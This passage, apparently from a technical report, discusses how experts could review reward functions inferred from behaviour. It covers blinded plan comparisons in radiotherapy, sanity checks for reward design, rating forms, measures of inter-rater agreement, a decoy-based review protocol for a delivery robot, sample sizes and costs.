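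The same nine people rated 65 plans for 15 patients without knowing how anyone had made them. On average, they rejected 4.4% of the plans from the agreed list, 14.8% of the plans the hospital had used and 26.7% of the plans from altered lists. If the altered plans count as decoys and those from the agreed list as sound, these rates give a d′ of about 1.1, with a strong bias towards acceptance. This figure is only a rough guide because many of the altered plans also used fewer radiation beams, and some may have been good plans. The reviewers saw all the plans for a patient at once, so a plan might also have looked unacceptable only because a better one was next to it.

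Cagni and colleagues admit that the blinding may have been imperfect, because the hospital had planned five of the treatments for a different type of machine and a reviewer might have recognised them. The workload was also a problem, so after ten patients the researchers cut the number of plans per patient from five to three.

### The choice of opponent

The result of a comparison depends heavily on what the new method is compared with. Huiskes, Astreinidou and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Blinded Clinical Assessment of Automated and Manual IMPT Plans*, asked three oncologists to compare plans from a wish-list with manual plans for 30 patients. The oncologists preferred the wish-list's plan in 88 of 90 comparisons and had no preference in the other two. The advantage was much smaller in *Automated radiotherapy planning for volumetric modulated arc therapy in lung cancer*, where four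 physicians preferred the automated plan in 34 of 60 comparisons and the manual plan in 13.

Wish-lists vary in quality. In *Updating approach for lexicographic optimization-based planning to improve cervical cancer plan quality*, two oncologists ranked a manual plan and plans from two versions of a wish-list for each of 20 patients. The oncologists put one version's plan first for 16 and 14 patients respectively, and each put the other version's plan first for only three. Inferred weights that beat only the weaker version would not have achieved much. This is a good reason to include several hand-written rewards, preferably from people working independently.

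The result expected by chance depends on how many plans each side enters. In *Knowledge-based planning for intensity-modulated proton therapy of the breast and chest wall*, a blinded physician ranked three plans for each of 20 patients, one clinical and one from each of two learned models. A model's plan came first in 11 cases, but random ranking would have put one first in about 13, because two of the three plans came from models. The two models' plans also seem to have been much alike, since the clinical plan came first nine times, last ten times and between them only once. If the physician was in effect choosing between two kinds of plan, each would be expected to win ten times by chance. On either calculation, the result is no evidence that the physician preferred the models' plans.

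If a comparison includes one inferred reward and three hand-written ones, the inferred reward would rank first only a quarter of the time by chance. Comparing it with each hand-written one separately is easier to interpret than counting how often it ranks first.

### Plans from inferred weights

None of these comparisons involved weights inferred from past decisions, which would be the nearest medical equivalent of an inferred reward. Researchers do infer such weights using inverse optimisation, which takes a plan that a clinic considered good and looks for the weights that would make that plan as close to the best as possible. According to the review *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a 2014 study found that a few objectives with weights inferred this way could recreate treatments designed with much more complicated models. *Models for predicting objective function weights in prostate cancer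 IMRT* extends the idea to predicting suitable weights for new patients.

A search found no study in which physicians reviewed treatment plans from inferred weights without knowing the plans' source. Physicians have reviewed plans from other learned models, as four did in *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*. But studies of inferred weights usually evaluate the plans by measuring the dose.

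In *Gamma knife knowledge-based planning with isocenter selection*, Zhang, Ruschin and Chan (2026) inferred the weights of five objectives for focused radiation treatment of the brain, covering the dose inside and around the target and the treatment time. In 20 patients, the best plans fitted the shape of the target more closely than the clinical plans, scoring 0.717 against 0.662, but took 27 minutes on average instead of 24. To choose the best plan for each patient, the researchers had to decide how to trade fit against time. They counted a plan as better if it improved the fit by at least 3% without adding more than three minutes. A physician might have weighed the added time differently, and the measurements cannot settle which trade-off is right.

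van Haveren, Heijmen and Breedveld, in *Automatic configuration of the reference point method* (2020), already had most of what a blinded comparison needs. They learned how to balance 22 objectives in head and neck cancer from as few as 20 past plans, which software had produced from a wish-list. In one test, a sum of dose measures favoured the learned version for 70 of 85 patients. The researchers also steered the learning with a table of their own preferences, so the result was partly hand-written. An oncologist could compare its plans with those from the original wish-list, and plans from a randomly altered list like those of Cagni and colleagues could serve as decoys.

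### What if the hand-written reward is wrong?

If reviewers prefer an inferred reward to a hand-written one, that shows only that they liked it better than the alternative. More than half of the practitioners who wrote rewards for Hungry-Thirsty submitted one that failed in some layout, so reviewers could strongly prefer an inferred reward that is still faulty. A preference for the hand-written reward is just as hard to interpret. Cagni and colleagues' reviewers rarely rejected plans from the agreed wish-list, but they had helped to write it. Their approval shows that the list captured what they wanted, but not whether patients would do better with it.

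Reviewers and engineers may also share a mistaken belief. Suppose the couriers' handbook forbids driving on grass, but experienced couriers cross the lawn whenever the pavement is crowded. The engineer follows the handbook and sets a high penalty for driving on grass. The inferred reward has a lower penalty because it is based on what couriers do. A reviewer who thinks of the handbook will prefer the engineer's version, even if the inferred reward accurately describes the couriers' choices.

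Organisers therefore need to decide in advance which question to ask reviewers. Asking "Which reward best describes how couriers decide?" tests whether the inference worked, while asking "Which reward should the robot follow?" draws on the reviewer's own judgement. A reviewer could reasonably choose the inferred reward for the first question and the hand-written one for the second.

A comparison with a weak reward is less misleading if reviewers judge each reward as acceptable or unacceptable before ranking them, because they can reject the winner as well. Using trips on which the rewards disagree also helps. Neither step shows that the reward experts prefer is correct. The MYCIN researchers openly accepted this limit and counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

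To test how reliably reviewers prefer the better reward, organisers could run the same comparison on simulated tasks where the true reward is known. Reviewers would read a description of what the simulated couriers care about, then compare an inferred reward, a hand-written one and a decoy. The organisers could compute the regret of each and count how often reviewers preferred the one with the lowest regret. A low count would be a reason to distrust similar reviewers' preferences on real tasks, but a high count would be only modest reassurance, because reviewers have no written description of real couriers' priorities.

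## What should a rating form ask, and do raters agree?

A reviewer who rejects an inferred reward may have noticed a missing feature, disliked a trade-off or misread the display, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. A rating form can ask about each of these separately. A search found no form designed for inferred rewards, but there is a good checklist for hand-written rewards that organisers could adapt. Even with a clear form, reviewers may disagree. MYCIN's evaluators often did, and agreement in recent studies of AI systems ranges from very high to almost none.

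### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks and apply them to published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in depth, writing to their authors for missing details. All ten used hand-written rewards, though Knox and colleagues suggest that the checks could partly evaluate learned rewards too. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

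| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how the agent behaves, not for what it achieves, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the eight examined in depth discussed such a guarantee |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that the reward ranks the opposite way from almost everyone | 7 of 9 rewards ranked crashing above staying parked |
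| Risk tolerance | A gamble that the reward favours and people would refuse | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that raises the total | No catastrophic case; one reward kept racing cars in the middle of the track |
| Missing features | An outcome that matters but doesn't affect the reward | No count |
| Redundant features | Two features that measure the same outcome | No count |
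| Trial-and-error design | A reward that its designers adjusted until an agent behaved well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | No mention of, say, the discount factor or what ends the task | 9 of 10 papers |

One of the shaped rewards penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Redundant features can mislead someone who reads the weights. If the delivery robot's reward penalised both distance and battery use, each metre would reduce the reward by more than the distance weight suggests.

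The last two checks are questions for the developer. Developers normally design rewards by trial and error. Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. A developer of an inferred reward can do something similar by rerunning the inference with different features until the weights look sensible. An expert's approval then means less, because the developer has already selected the reward for looking right.

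### Crashing or staying parked

Knox and colleagues check the preference order by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards allow this comparison, and the tenth comes from a task in which collisions appear to be impossible.

The arithmetic is simplest for the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely and 2 points for leaving the lane completely. On a 1 km route at 60 km/h, a car that crashes halfway scores 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501. A parked car scores 0, and a car that arrives safely scores 1,003. The penalties for the crash equal about 2 metres of progress. Six other rewards have the same fault, although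 one is for a racing game, where a crash matters less.

Suppose the designers raise the penalty for a crash to 1,000 points. The crash now scores −499, so the three outcomes are in the right order, but the reward still tolerates far too much risk. Knox and colleagues measure this by finding the probability of success, p, at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

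Here 0 = 1,003p − 499(1 − p), so p is 0.33. An agent that maximises this reward would drive rather than stay parked even if two trips in three ended in a crash, which is about one crash per kilometre.

The two published rewards that passed the parked-car test reach this point at one crash per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km. Even the stricter one would favour driving that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds do. The CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million points to favour driving only when it is at least as safe as those teenagers'.

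One objection is that an agent facing such a penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

The delivery robot's reward also fails a version of the parked-car test. A robot that never leaves the depot scores 0, which is higher than route C's −38. Comparing the three routes didn't reveal this problem because they all end at the customer's door. An inference method that compares only completed deliveries would miss it too, since it doesn't need to estimate the value of a delivery.

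### Turning the checks into questions

"Are the weights reasonable?" is a poor item for a form because reviewers have to work out what the weights lead to and decide for themselves what "reasonable" means. People also use unlabelled scales differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the eight people who rated trajectories for a reward-learning algorithm differed widely in how many rating classes they used and how often they used each.

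A better item describes a choice the reviewer can picture:

| Possible fault | Vague item | Answerable item |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Are the relevant features present? | Before seeing the reward: what would you consider when choosing a route? After: the robot ignores these things on your list. When would that matter? |
| Wrong sign | Are the signs right? | Two trips differ only in that one has 5 m more on grass. Which should score higher? |
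| Bad trade-off | Are the weights reasonable? | How many extra metres should the robot travel to avoid one metre close to a person? What are the lowest and highest answers you would accept? |
| Extreme case | Is the reward safe? | Rank these: the robot delivers the parcel, stays at the depot, or hits a pedestrian halfway. |
| Loophole | Could an agent exploit the reward? | Describe the worst trip that you think might still score well. |

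The organisers can compare most of these answers with the reward themselves. If the reward has weights of 1 for distance and 8 for closeness to people, the robot will travel up to 8 extra metres to avoid one metre close to a person. If a courier's best answer is 7 and the acceptable range is 4 to 12, the weight of 8 passes. If the reward is a neural network with no such weights to read, the organisers can lengthen one of two trips until both have the same return, then compare the added distance with the courier's answer.

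The points on the scale need descriptions too. For the trade-off item, they could be:

- 2 (acceptable): the reward's figure is within the reviewer's range.
- 1 (doubtful): the figure is outside the range, but the reviewer would allow every route it leads to on a set of test streets.
- 0 (unacceptable): the figure is outside the range, and the reviewer would forbid at least one of those routes.

*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) uses a similar three-point scale to rate a driving model's explanations. On grounding, for example, an explanation scores 0 if it conflicts with the visible scene, and 1 if it uses some of the relevant evidence but misses or misreads a minor cue.

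Asking about more than one distance also helps. A weighted sum implies that a robot willing to go 8 m further to avoid 1 m of travel close to a person would go 80 m further to avoid 10 m. If a courier answers 8 m and 30 m, no single weight can match both answers, so the fault is in the form of the reward.

Nobody appears to have tested whether items like these help reviewers of inferred rewards to find more faults.

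### Three measures of agreement

Suppose two experts, Mia and Leo, judge the same 20 rewards. Both accept 12 and both reject 3. Mia accepts three that Leo rejects, and Leo accepts two that Mia rejects. They agree on 15 of the 20, or 75%, but two people who accept most rewards will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Beyond kappa* explains, it compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, pₑ:

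κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Mia accepts 75% of the rewards and Leo accepts 70%. By chance, both would accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% and both would reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.60. Their observed agreement is 0.75, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories, such as "accept" and "reject". Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and weighted kappa treats large disagreements on an ordered scale as worse than small ones.

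Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it works for any number of reviewers, for ordered scales, and when each reviewer sees only some of the rewards. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Mia and Leo's alpha is 0.39, almost the same as their kappa. According to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), researchers generally treat values above 0.80 as strong agreement and 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable.

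The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical ratings, such as scores from 1 to 10. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the rewards:

ICC = V(rewards) / (V(rewards) + V(reviewers) + V(error))

V(reviewers) is the variation due to some reviewers being stricter than others, and V(error) is the remaining variation. As *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, ICC(2,1) describes the reliability of one reviewer's scores and ICC(2,k) that of the average of k reviewers. ICC(2,k) is higher because averaging divides V(reviewers) and V(error) by k. A published ICC therefore means little unless it is labeled as one or the other.

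The ICC also depends on which rewards the organisers choose. If reviewers have an ICC of 0.88 on a set that includes some obviously terrible rewards, replacing these with rewards that have subtler flaws could cut V(rewards) to a quarter. The ICC would then fall to 0.65, even though the reviewers were just as careful.

### When nearly every reward is acceptable

Kappa has a similar weakness when one verdict is much more common than the other. In all three cases below, Mia and Leo agree on 15 of 20 rewards and split on the other five as before:

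| Both accept | Both reject | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Rejections that the other expert shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 14 of 19 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 6 of 11 |
| 15 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.68 | 0 of 5 |

Kappa falls because two people who accept nearly everything would agree most of the time even if they ignored the rewards. In the last row, the agreement expected by chance is 78%, which is higher than the raters' actual agreement. Kappa can be unfair to experts when nearly all the rewards really are acceptable. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that experts then get no credit for recognising this.

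*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports an extreme example. Three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 medical trials had randomised individuals or communities. They agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.042 because nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.881. Zec and colleagues suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate.

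That advice is risky for a review of rewards. In the last row of the table, AC1 is at its highest although Mia and Leo never rejected the same reward. Rejections matter most in such a review, so organisers should report how many rejections the experts had in common, along with more than one coefficient. The choice of coefficient can change the conclusion. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, four raters gave mostly favourable scores, and their agreement was 0.704 by AC2, the version of Gwet's measure for ordered scales, but 0.633 by Krippendorff's alpha. Adding decoys reduces the problem by making the numbers of acceptances and rejections more equal.

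### How well have experts agreed?

A search found no figures on how well experts agree when they rate reward weights or cost maps. Such figures do exist for ratings of behaviour and of AI systems' answers, and agreement tends to be higher when raters judge something they can see.

In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts scored recordings of robot arms from 1 to 10, based on whether the robot succeeded, how smoothly and quickly it moved, and whether it visibly hit anything. The ICC for a single expert was 0.88. But the experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded, and 37% had failed, so some of their agreement probably came from this shared knowledge. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), two senior clinicians rated 40 attempts by AI agents at clinical tasks and also reached an ICC of 0.88, with a weighted kappa of 0.82.

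The same raters can agree more on one item than on another. In *Text2Scenario* (2025), judges of 23 simulated traffic scenes had an ICC of 0.92 on whether a scene matched its description but 0.76 on whether the driving was rational. The researchers attribute the lower figure to differences in the judges' driving experience.

*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) has the ratings closest in purpose to a reward review. It checked a learned reward model against three clinicians' ratings of psychiatric answers, but the clinicians did not rate the reward model itself. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.63 to 0.89 on five yes-or-no questions about errors.

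Two studies of mental health chatbots suggest how much the form may matter. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses on eight five-point scales. Although every point had a detailed description and the psychiatrists had practised together for 90 minutes, the ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three of six clinicians rated each of 90 conversations, and alpha was 0.77.

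Bentley and colleagues' form had 30 items, each tied to one criterion, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. Such specific items probably helped raters agree, but the studies differ in other ways. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for the same company and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. Some of their agreement was automatic, because a conversation with no sign of risk received "not relevant" on four of the five dimensions.

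The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about whether a chatbot made its limits clear. One gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 and later explained that a high score required the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Bentley and colleagues settled the question in advance by classing a failure to disclose AI status as "suboptimal but low potential for harm" on their form. Form designers can therefore raise agreement by making a value judgement for reviewers. Organisers of a reward review should decide openly which judgements to make this way.

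Adding items to a form doesn't guarantee more information. In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists rated the severity and likelihood of harm separately, but the two ratings correlated at 0.91, which suggests that both reflected one overall impression. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm. A form for rating reward functions should state what each end of the scale means next to every item.

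Studies also label similar levels of agreement differently. Jafari and colleagues call an overall ICC of 0.269 "poor", while *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) calls 0.272 "fair".

### Agreement is not correctness

Experts can agree because they make the same mistake. Zec and colleagues admit that their evaluators classified most trials as having the most common design partly because they lacked the expertise to recognise other designs. Similarly, two reviewers who judge situations one at a time might both wrongly approve P25's reward for Hungry-Thirsty.

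Experts can also have low agreement without guessing. Suppose two reviewers are each as good as Ana, who rejected 70% of decoys and 30% of sound rewards, and their mistakes are unrelated. If half of the rewards are decoys, they will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), for a kappa of 0.16. Two reviewers who reject every reward with untidy decimals would have a kappa of 1 but might have no skill. The second pair's kappa is far higher, but both pairs' verdicts on decoys would show which pair to trust.

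If the question has a right answer, disagreement limits how accurate the experts can be. Whenever Mia and Leo disagreed, one of them was wrong, so at least 5 of their 40 verdicts were mistakes.

Some questions on the form may have no single right answer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people, most of them unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, to label the same 50 recordings of an agent picking apples as respectful or not. Their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa = 0.336). They mentioned 12 considerations, and only one pair of participants used the same set.

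Blair and colleagues then trained one model on each person's labels and another on everyone's labels combined. The pooled model scored 48%, no better than guessing, while the individual models averaged 59%. The pooled model had 21 times as much data, so it should have done better if people had shared a standard and differed only through carelessness. In a second study, nine people judged driving dilemmas and agreed somewhat more, with a kappa of 0.460. The pooled model in that study roughly matched the individual ones in one comparison (77% against 79%) and beat them in another (77% against 67%). Organisers with enough ratings could use the same comparison to test whether reviewers of a reward hold different values or are merely inconsistent.

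Jafari and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by interviewing their psychiatrists. One put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and one stressed cultural context. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have described their reasoning as more consistent than it was. But the scores also differed in a consistent direction, with one psychiatrist scoring higher than another in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%.

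Reviewers may also disagree because they lack information. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, three people rated activations of automatic emergency braking, and all three gave the same rating to more than two-thirds of them. The replays showed only boxes seen from above, and the researchers suspect the raters would have agreed more if they had seen the driver's view.

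### Averaging, discussion and separate reports

Averaging works well when reviewers are estimating the same thing and their errors are unrelated. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, the ICC for overall quality rose from 0.272 for one clinician to 0.529 for the average of three. Averages from different groups of three clinicians would therefore probably agree more closely than single clinicians' ratings, but they could still be wrong. For clinical accuracy, the ICC was only 0.223 even after averaging.

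An average can be misleading when reviewers hold different values. Suppose the inferred reward implies that the robot should travel 8 extra metres to avoid travelling one metre close to a person. One courier would have it travel 2 extra metres, and another 14. Their average is 8, so the reward appears to match the reviewers' views perfectly, although neither courier agrees with it.

Discussion can correct slips and fill gaps in what reviewers know, as when a courier remembers that the lawn was flooded. But a confident reviewer may persuade the rest, or the group may compromise without recording the objection. The clinicians in *Seeing Is Not Acting* first rated independently, and the researchers calculated agreement from those ratings. The clinicians then resolved their differences by returning to the recordings and the written scale points. A reward review should follow the same order, because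 agreement after discussion is weak evidence of what each expert would have noticed alone.

With separate reporting, the organisers list each reviewer's verdict and reasons and state how many would accept the reward, which keeps the disagreement visible. Jafari and colleagues favour methods that preserve disagreement, and Blair and colleagues argue that separate models of people's preferences allow an open choice about how to balance them. But a robot can follow only one reward at a time, so somebody still has to choose one.

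The ranges from the trade-off item make that choice easier. If one courier accepts anything from 3 to 9 extra metres and another accepts 6 to 15, both would accept 8, even if their best answers are far apart. If the ranges don't overlap, no weight will satisfy both couriers, and whoever is responsible for the robot has to decide whose view should count for more.

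## What would a complete review look like, and how large must it be?

A single review can combine decoys, masking, hand-written rewards and a rating form. Nobody appears to have run such a review on an inferred reward, so the protocol below is an illustration. It uses 12 couriers and 24 rewards, which is a lot of work for the couriers but still leaves wide margins of error.

### A protocol for the delivery robot

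1. The organisers write down the question ("Should the robot follow this reward on these streets?") and the pass marks. The verdicts will count only if the couriers, on average, reject at least 70% of the decoys and at most 30% of the sound rewards. The inferred reward then passes if at least seven of the 12 accept it.
2. They freeze the inferred reward. If the developer reruns the inference later, the new reward needs a new review.
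3. They prepare 24 rewards: the inferred one, two that engineers wrote independently, ten decoys, ten sound controls, and a repeat of one control. Half of the decoys and controls come from simulated neighbourhoods, where the organisers know the true reward and describe its priorities to the couriers. The other half use the real streets, and a separate panel of couriers has unanimously rejected the decoys and accepted the controls.
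4. The couriers practise on a few other rewards, with feedback, until they understand the display and the form.
5. Each courier records their own trade-offs, then judges the 24 rewards alone and in a random order, giving a verdict and a reason for each.
6. The couriers guess which of the 24 is the one under review, which shows whether the masking worked.
7. The organisers score the decoys and controls while the other verdicts stay sealed.
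8. They open the verdicts on the inferred and hand-written rewards. If the couriers missed the pass mark on the decoys, the review has no result, which is different from a failed reward.

The organisers check the score on the decoys first, because they could easily find excuses for a poor one if they already knew that the couriers liked the inferred reward.

The closest precedent for the whole sequence is a medical study in which a language model was the reviewer. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies and had GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 models without telling it that any flaws were planted. They fixed the answer key and the judging rules before the first audit.

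They also reviewed their own set-up before starting and changed seven things. Error messages from the query tool would have exposed the code that added the flaw, and one planted flaw had almost no effect. One of their rules still worked badly. They expected at most 10% of the reported problems to fail an automatic check, but 60% did, mostly because GPT-6 Astra reported real irregularities that were smaller than the check's threshold. Organisers of a reward review could look for such problems in a dry run with two or three couriers whose verdicts don't count.

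### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a reviewer rejects 70% of flawed rewards and 30% of sound ones, as Ana did, and half of the rewards that developers submit are flawed. Out of 100 rewards, the reviewer accepts 15 of the 50 flawed ones and 35 of the 50 sound ones. An accepted reward is therefore still flawed with probability 15/50, or 0.30. In general,

P(flawed | accepted) = (1 − h)q / [(1 − h)q + (1 − f)(1 − q)]

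where h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and q the share of submitted rewards that are flawed. If only a fifth of them are flawed, the probability falls to 0.10, and if four fifths are, it rises to 0.63. Organisers can't take q from the review itself, because they chose how many decoys to include. They have to estimate it from earlier projects or report the result for several values.

If three reviewers are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three accept a flawed reward 2.7% of the time (0.3³) and a sound one 34.3% of the time (0.7³). If half the rewards under review are flawed, a reward that all three accept has about a 7% chance of being flawed.

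But couriers from the same depot probably make some of the same mistakes. Suppose one flawed reward in five has a fault that none of them can see, such as a strange value on a street they never use. They reject only 30% of these rewards, the same rate as for sound ones. If they reject 80% of the other flawed rewards, each courier's hit rate is still 70%, so the individual hit rates don't reveal the blind spot.

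| Rule for passing a reward | Sound rewards that pass | Probability that a passed reward is flawed, if mistakes are unrelated | With the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts | 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| At least two of three accept | 78% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| All three accept | 34% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| At least seven of 12 accept | 88% | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Requiring all three to accept also blocks two thirds of the sound rewards. The seven-of-12 rule avoids that, but even a thousand couriers would not bring the probability below 0.17 with the blind spot. One engineer who computes the robot's route on unused streets might help more than another dozen couriers.

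A vote also leaves out the reviewers' reasons. If one courier objects that the robot would drive through the queue at the bus stop, the organisers can compute the route to check. If the objection is right, it should outweigh 11 acceptances.

These probabilities also assume that couriers catch faults in the inferred reward as often as they catch decoys, which may not be true.

### Why sixteen choices are too few

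Organisers might first want to know whether a particular reviewer does better than guessing. Suppose they show the reviewer 16 pairs, each with a decoy and a sound reward. Someone who guesses gets 11 or more right 10.5% of the time and 12 or more right 3.8% of the time, so a reviewer needs at least 12 correct choices to beat guessing at the usual 5% level.

A reviewer who is right 65% of the time, the rate for practitioners who chose between Hungry-Thirsty rewards unaided, gets at least 12 of 16 pairs right only 29% of the time. This chance of detecting a real ability is the test's statistical power. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which would take about 70 pairs for this reviewer. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, 16 pairs give a power of 80%.

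A short test can therefore confirm that an excellent reviewer has some skill, but it can't show that a mediocre one has none. Organisers who dismissed everyone with fewer than 12 correct choices would lose most of the reviewers with modest skill.

### More reviewers or more rewards?

Seven reviewers who judge ten pairs each also produce 70 choices, but these are not 70 independent pieces of evidence. Choices by the same person share that person's skill, and choices about the same pair share its difficulty. To draw conclusions about couriers and faults in general, organisers have to treat both the reviewers and the rewards as samples. For a group's average hit rate, the standard error (SE) follows from

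SE² = V(reviewers)/R + V(decoys)/D + V(rest)/(R × D)

where R is the number of reviewers, D the number of decoys that each of them judges, and each V a variance. Adding reviewers shrinks the first term but not the second, and adding decoys does the reverse.

Suppose the average hit rate is 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between reviewers and 20 between decoys. Nobody has measured either standard deviation for rewards. Each of the four designs below produces 300 verdicts.

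| Reviewers | Decoys for each | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | ±20 points |
| 3 | 100 | ±13 points |
| 12 | 25 | ±11 points |
| 30 | 10 | ±14 points |

Treating the verdicts as independent would give a margin of ±5 points for every design. With one reviewer, the margin stays near ±20 points no matter how many decoys that person judges, because the organisers still don't know how much other couriers differ.

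Studies of other human judgements show the same limits. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports simulated ratings of 100 documents with three judgements per summary, in which power depended on how many people supplied the judgements, from three to 75, even though the total number of judgements stayed the same. Having too few items can limit power just as much. According to *Power contours* (2019), variation between items limits power even with an infinite number of participants. In an example from word-production research in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024), power with 20 items was below 60% even with 96 participants.

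The illustrated protocol, with 12 couriers and ten decoys, has a margin of about ±15 points. If the observed hit rate is 70%, the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 85%, so the result is a weak basis for a pass mark of 70%. The organisers could reduce the margin to about ±11 points without lengthening the sessions by making 40 decoys and giving each courier a different set of ten, but they would have fewer shared verdicts for measuring agreement.

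Most reviews are too small to detect slight differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports that, in simulations of people rating computer-written text, detecting a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items, even when raters and items varied little. A review of 24 rewards is too small to reliably show that couriers slightly prefer an inferred reward to a hand-written one.

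### What it costs

The study by Muslimani and colleagues gives a rough idea of the time involved. Practitioners who saw only the rewards took an average of 11 minutes for four choices, or just under three minutes per choice, and those rewards had only four numbers. With the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, they took less than six minutes for four choices, not counting the time an expert needs to rank the recordings. All 12 choices took about 23 minutes of a 90-minute session, and the rest went to instructions, a quiz, a practice game, video clips and questionnaires.

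At three minutes per reward and an hour for everything else, each courier in the illustrated protocol would need about two and a quarter hours, or 26 hours for all 12. Seven eighths of the judging time would go to decoys and controls. A delivery company could probably spare that time, but a hospital with three suitable specialists could not find 12. Long sessions also tire people, and several of the practitioners found comparing rewards slow and tedious. Splitting the work into two sittings would help, but some reviewers might finish very late, like MYCIN's slower evaluators, or not at all.

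Smaller reviews are possible, but each gives something up:

| Version | Expert time | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 26 hours | |
| One courier judges all 24 rewards | 2 hours | Any idea of how other couriers would judge |
| Three couriers judge the inferred reward, a hand-written one, a gross decoy and a control | 3 to 4 hours | A useful hit rate, since someone who guesses judges both test rewards correctly a quarter of the time |
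| A program compares the reward with an expert's ranking of a dozen trips | Under an hour | Faults that none of those trips reveal |
| A language model lists possible faults and couriers check them | Depends on the length of the list | Faults that the model misses |

Even the smallest review can fix the question in advance, record trade-offs first, hide the source, and collect verdicts separately, because these steps add almost no work.

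Running automatic checks before expert review also makes sense. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes CARD, a system that tests whether a new reward scores stored successful trajectories above failed ones, and doesn't train an agent on a reward that fails. *HERALD* (2026) applies a similar idea to rewards for language models that search for information and cite it. A program runs the reward on pairs of answers in which one answer breaks a rule, and checks which scores higher. During training, only 18 of 58,368 trajectories triggered the added detector, so someone who watched a sample of the agent's behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

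For the delivery robot, such pairs might compare a completed delivery with staying at the depot, or a detour with driving through the bus stop. Recorded trips would be less useful because the inference method has already fitted the reward to them.

### Language models as first-pass reviewers

Language models can do repetitive review cheaply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average cost of about $0.60 for a model to audit one test task. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models audited 50 tasks and their scoring rules for under $15. On one set of tasks, their findings exactly matched 83.3% of the revisions that experts had made independently. But the findings still needed expert review, and the models' ratings of confidence and severity were unreliable.

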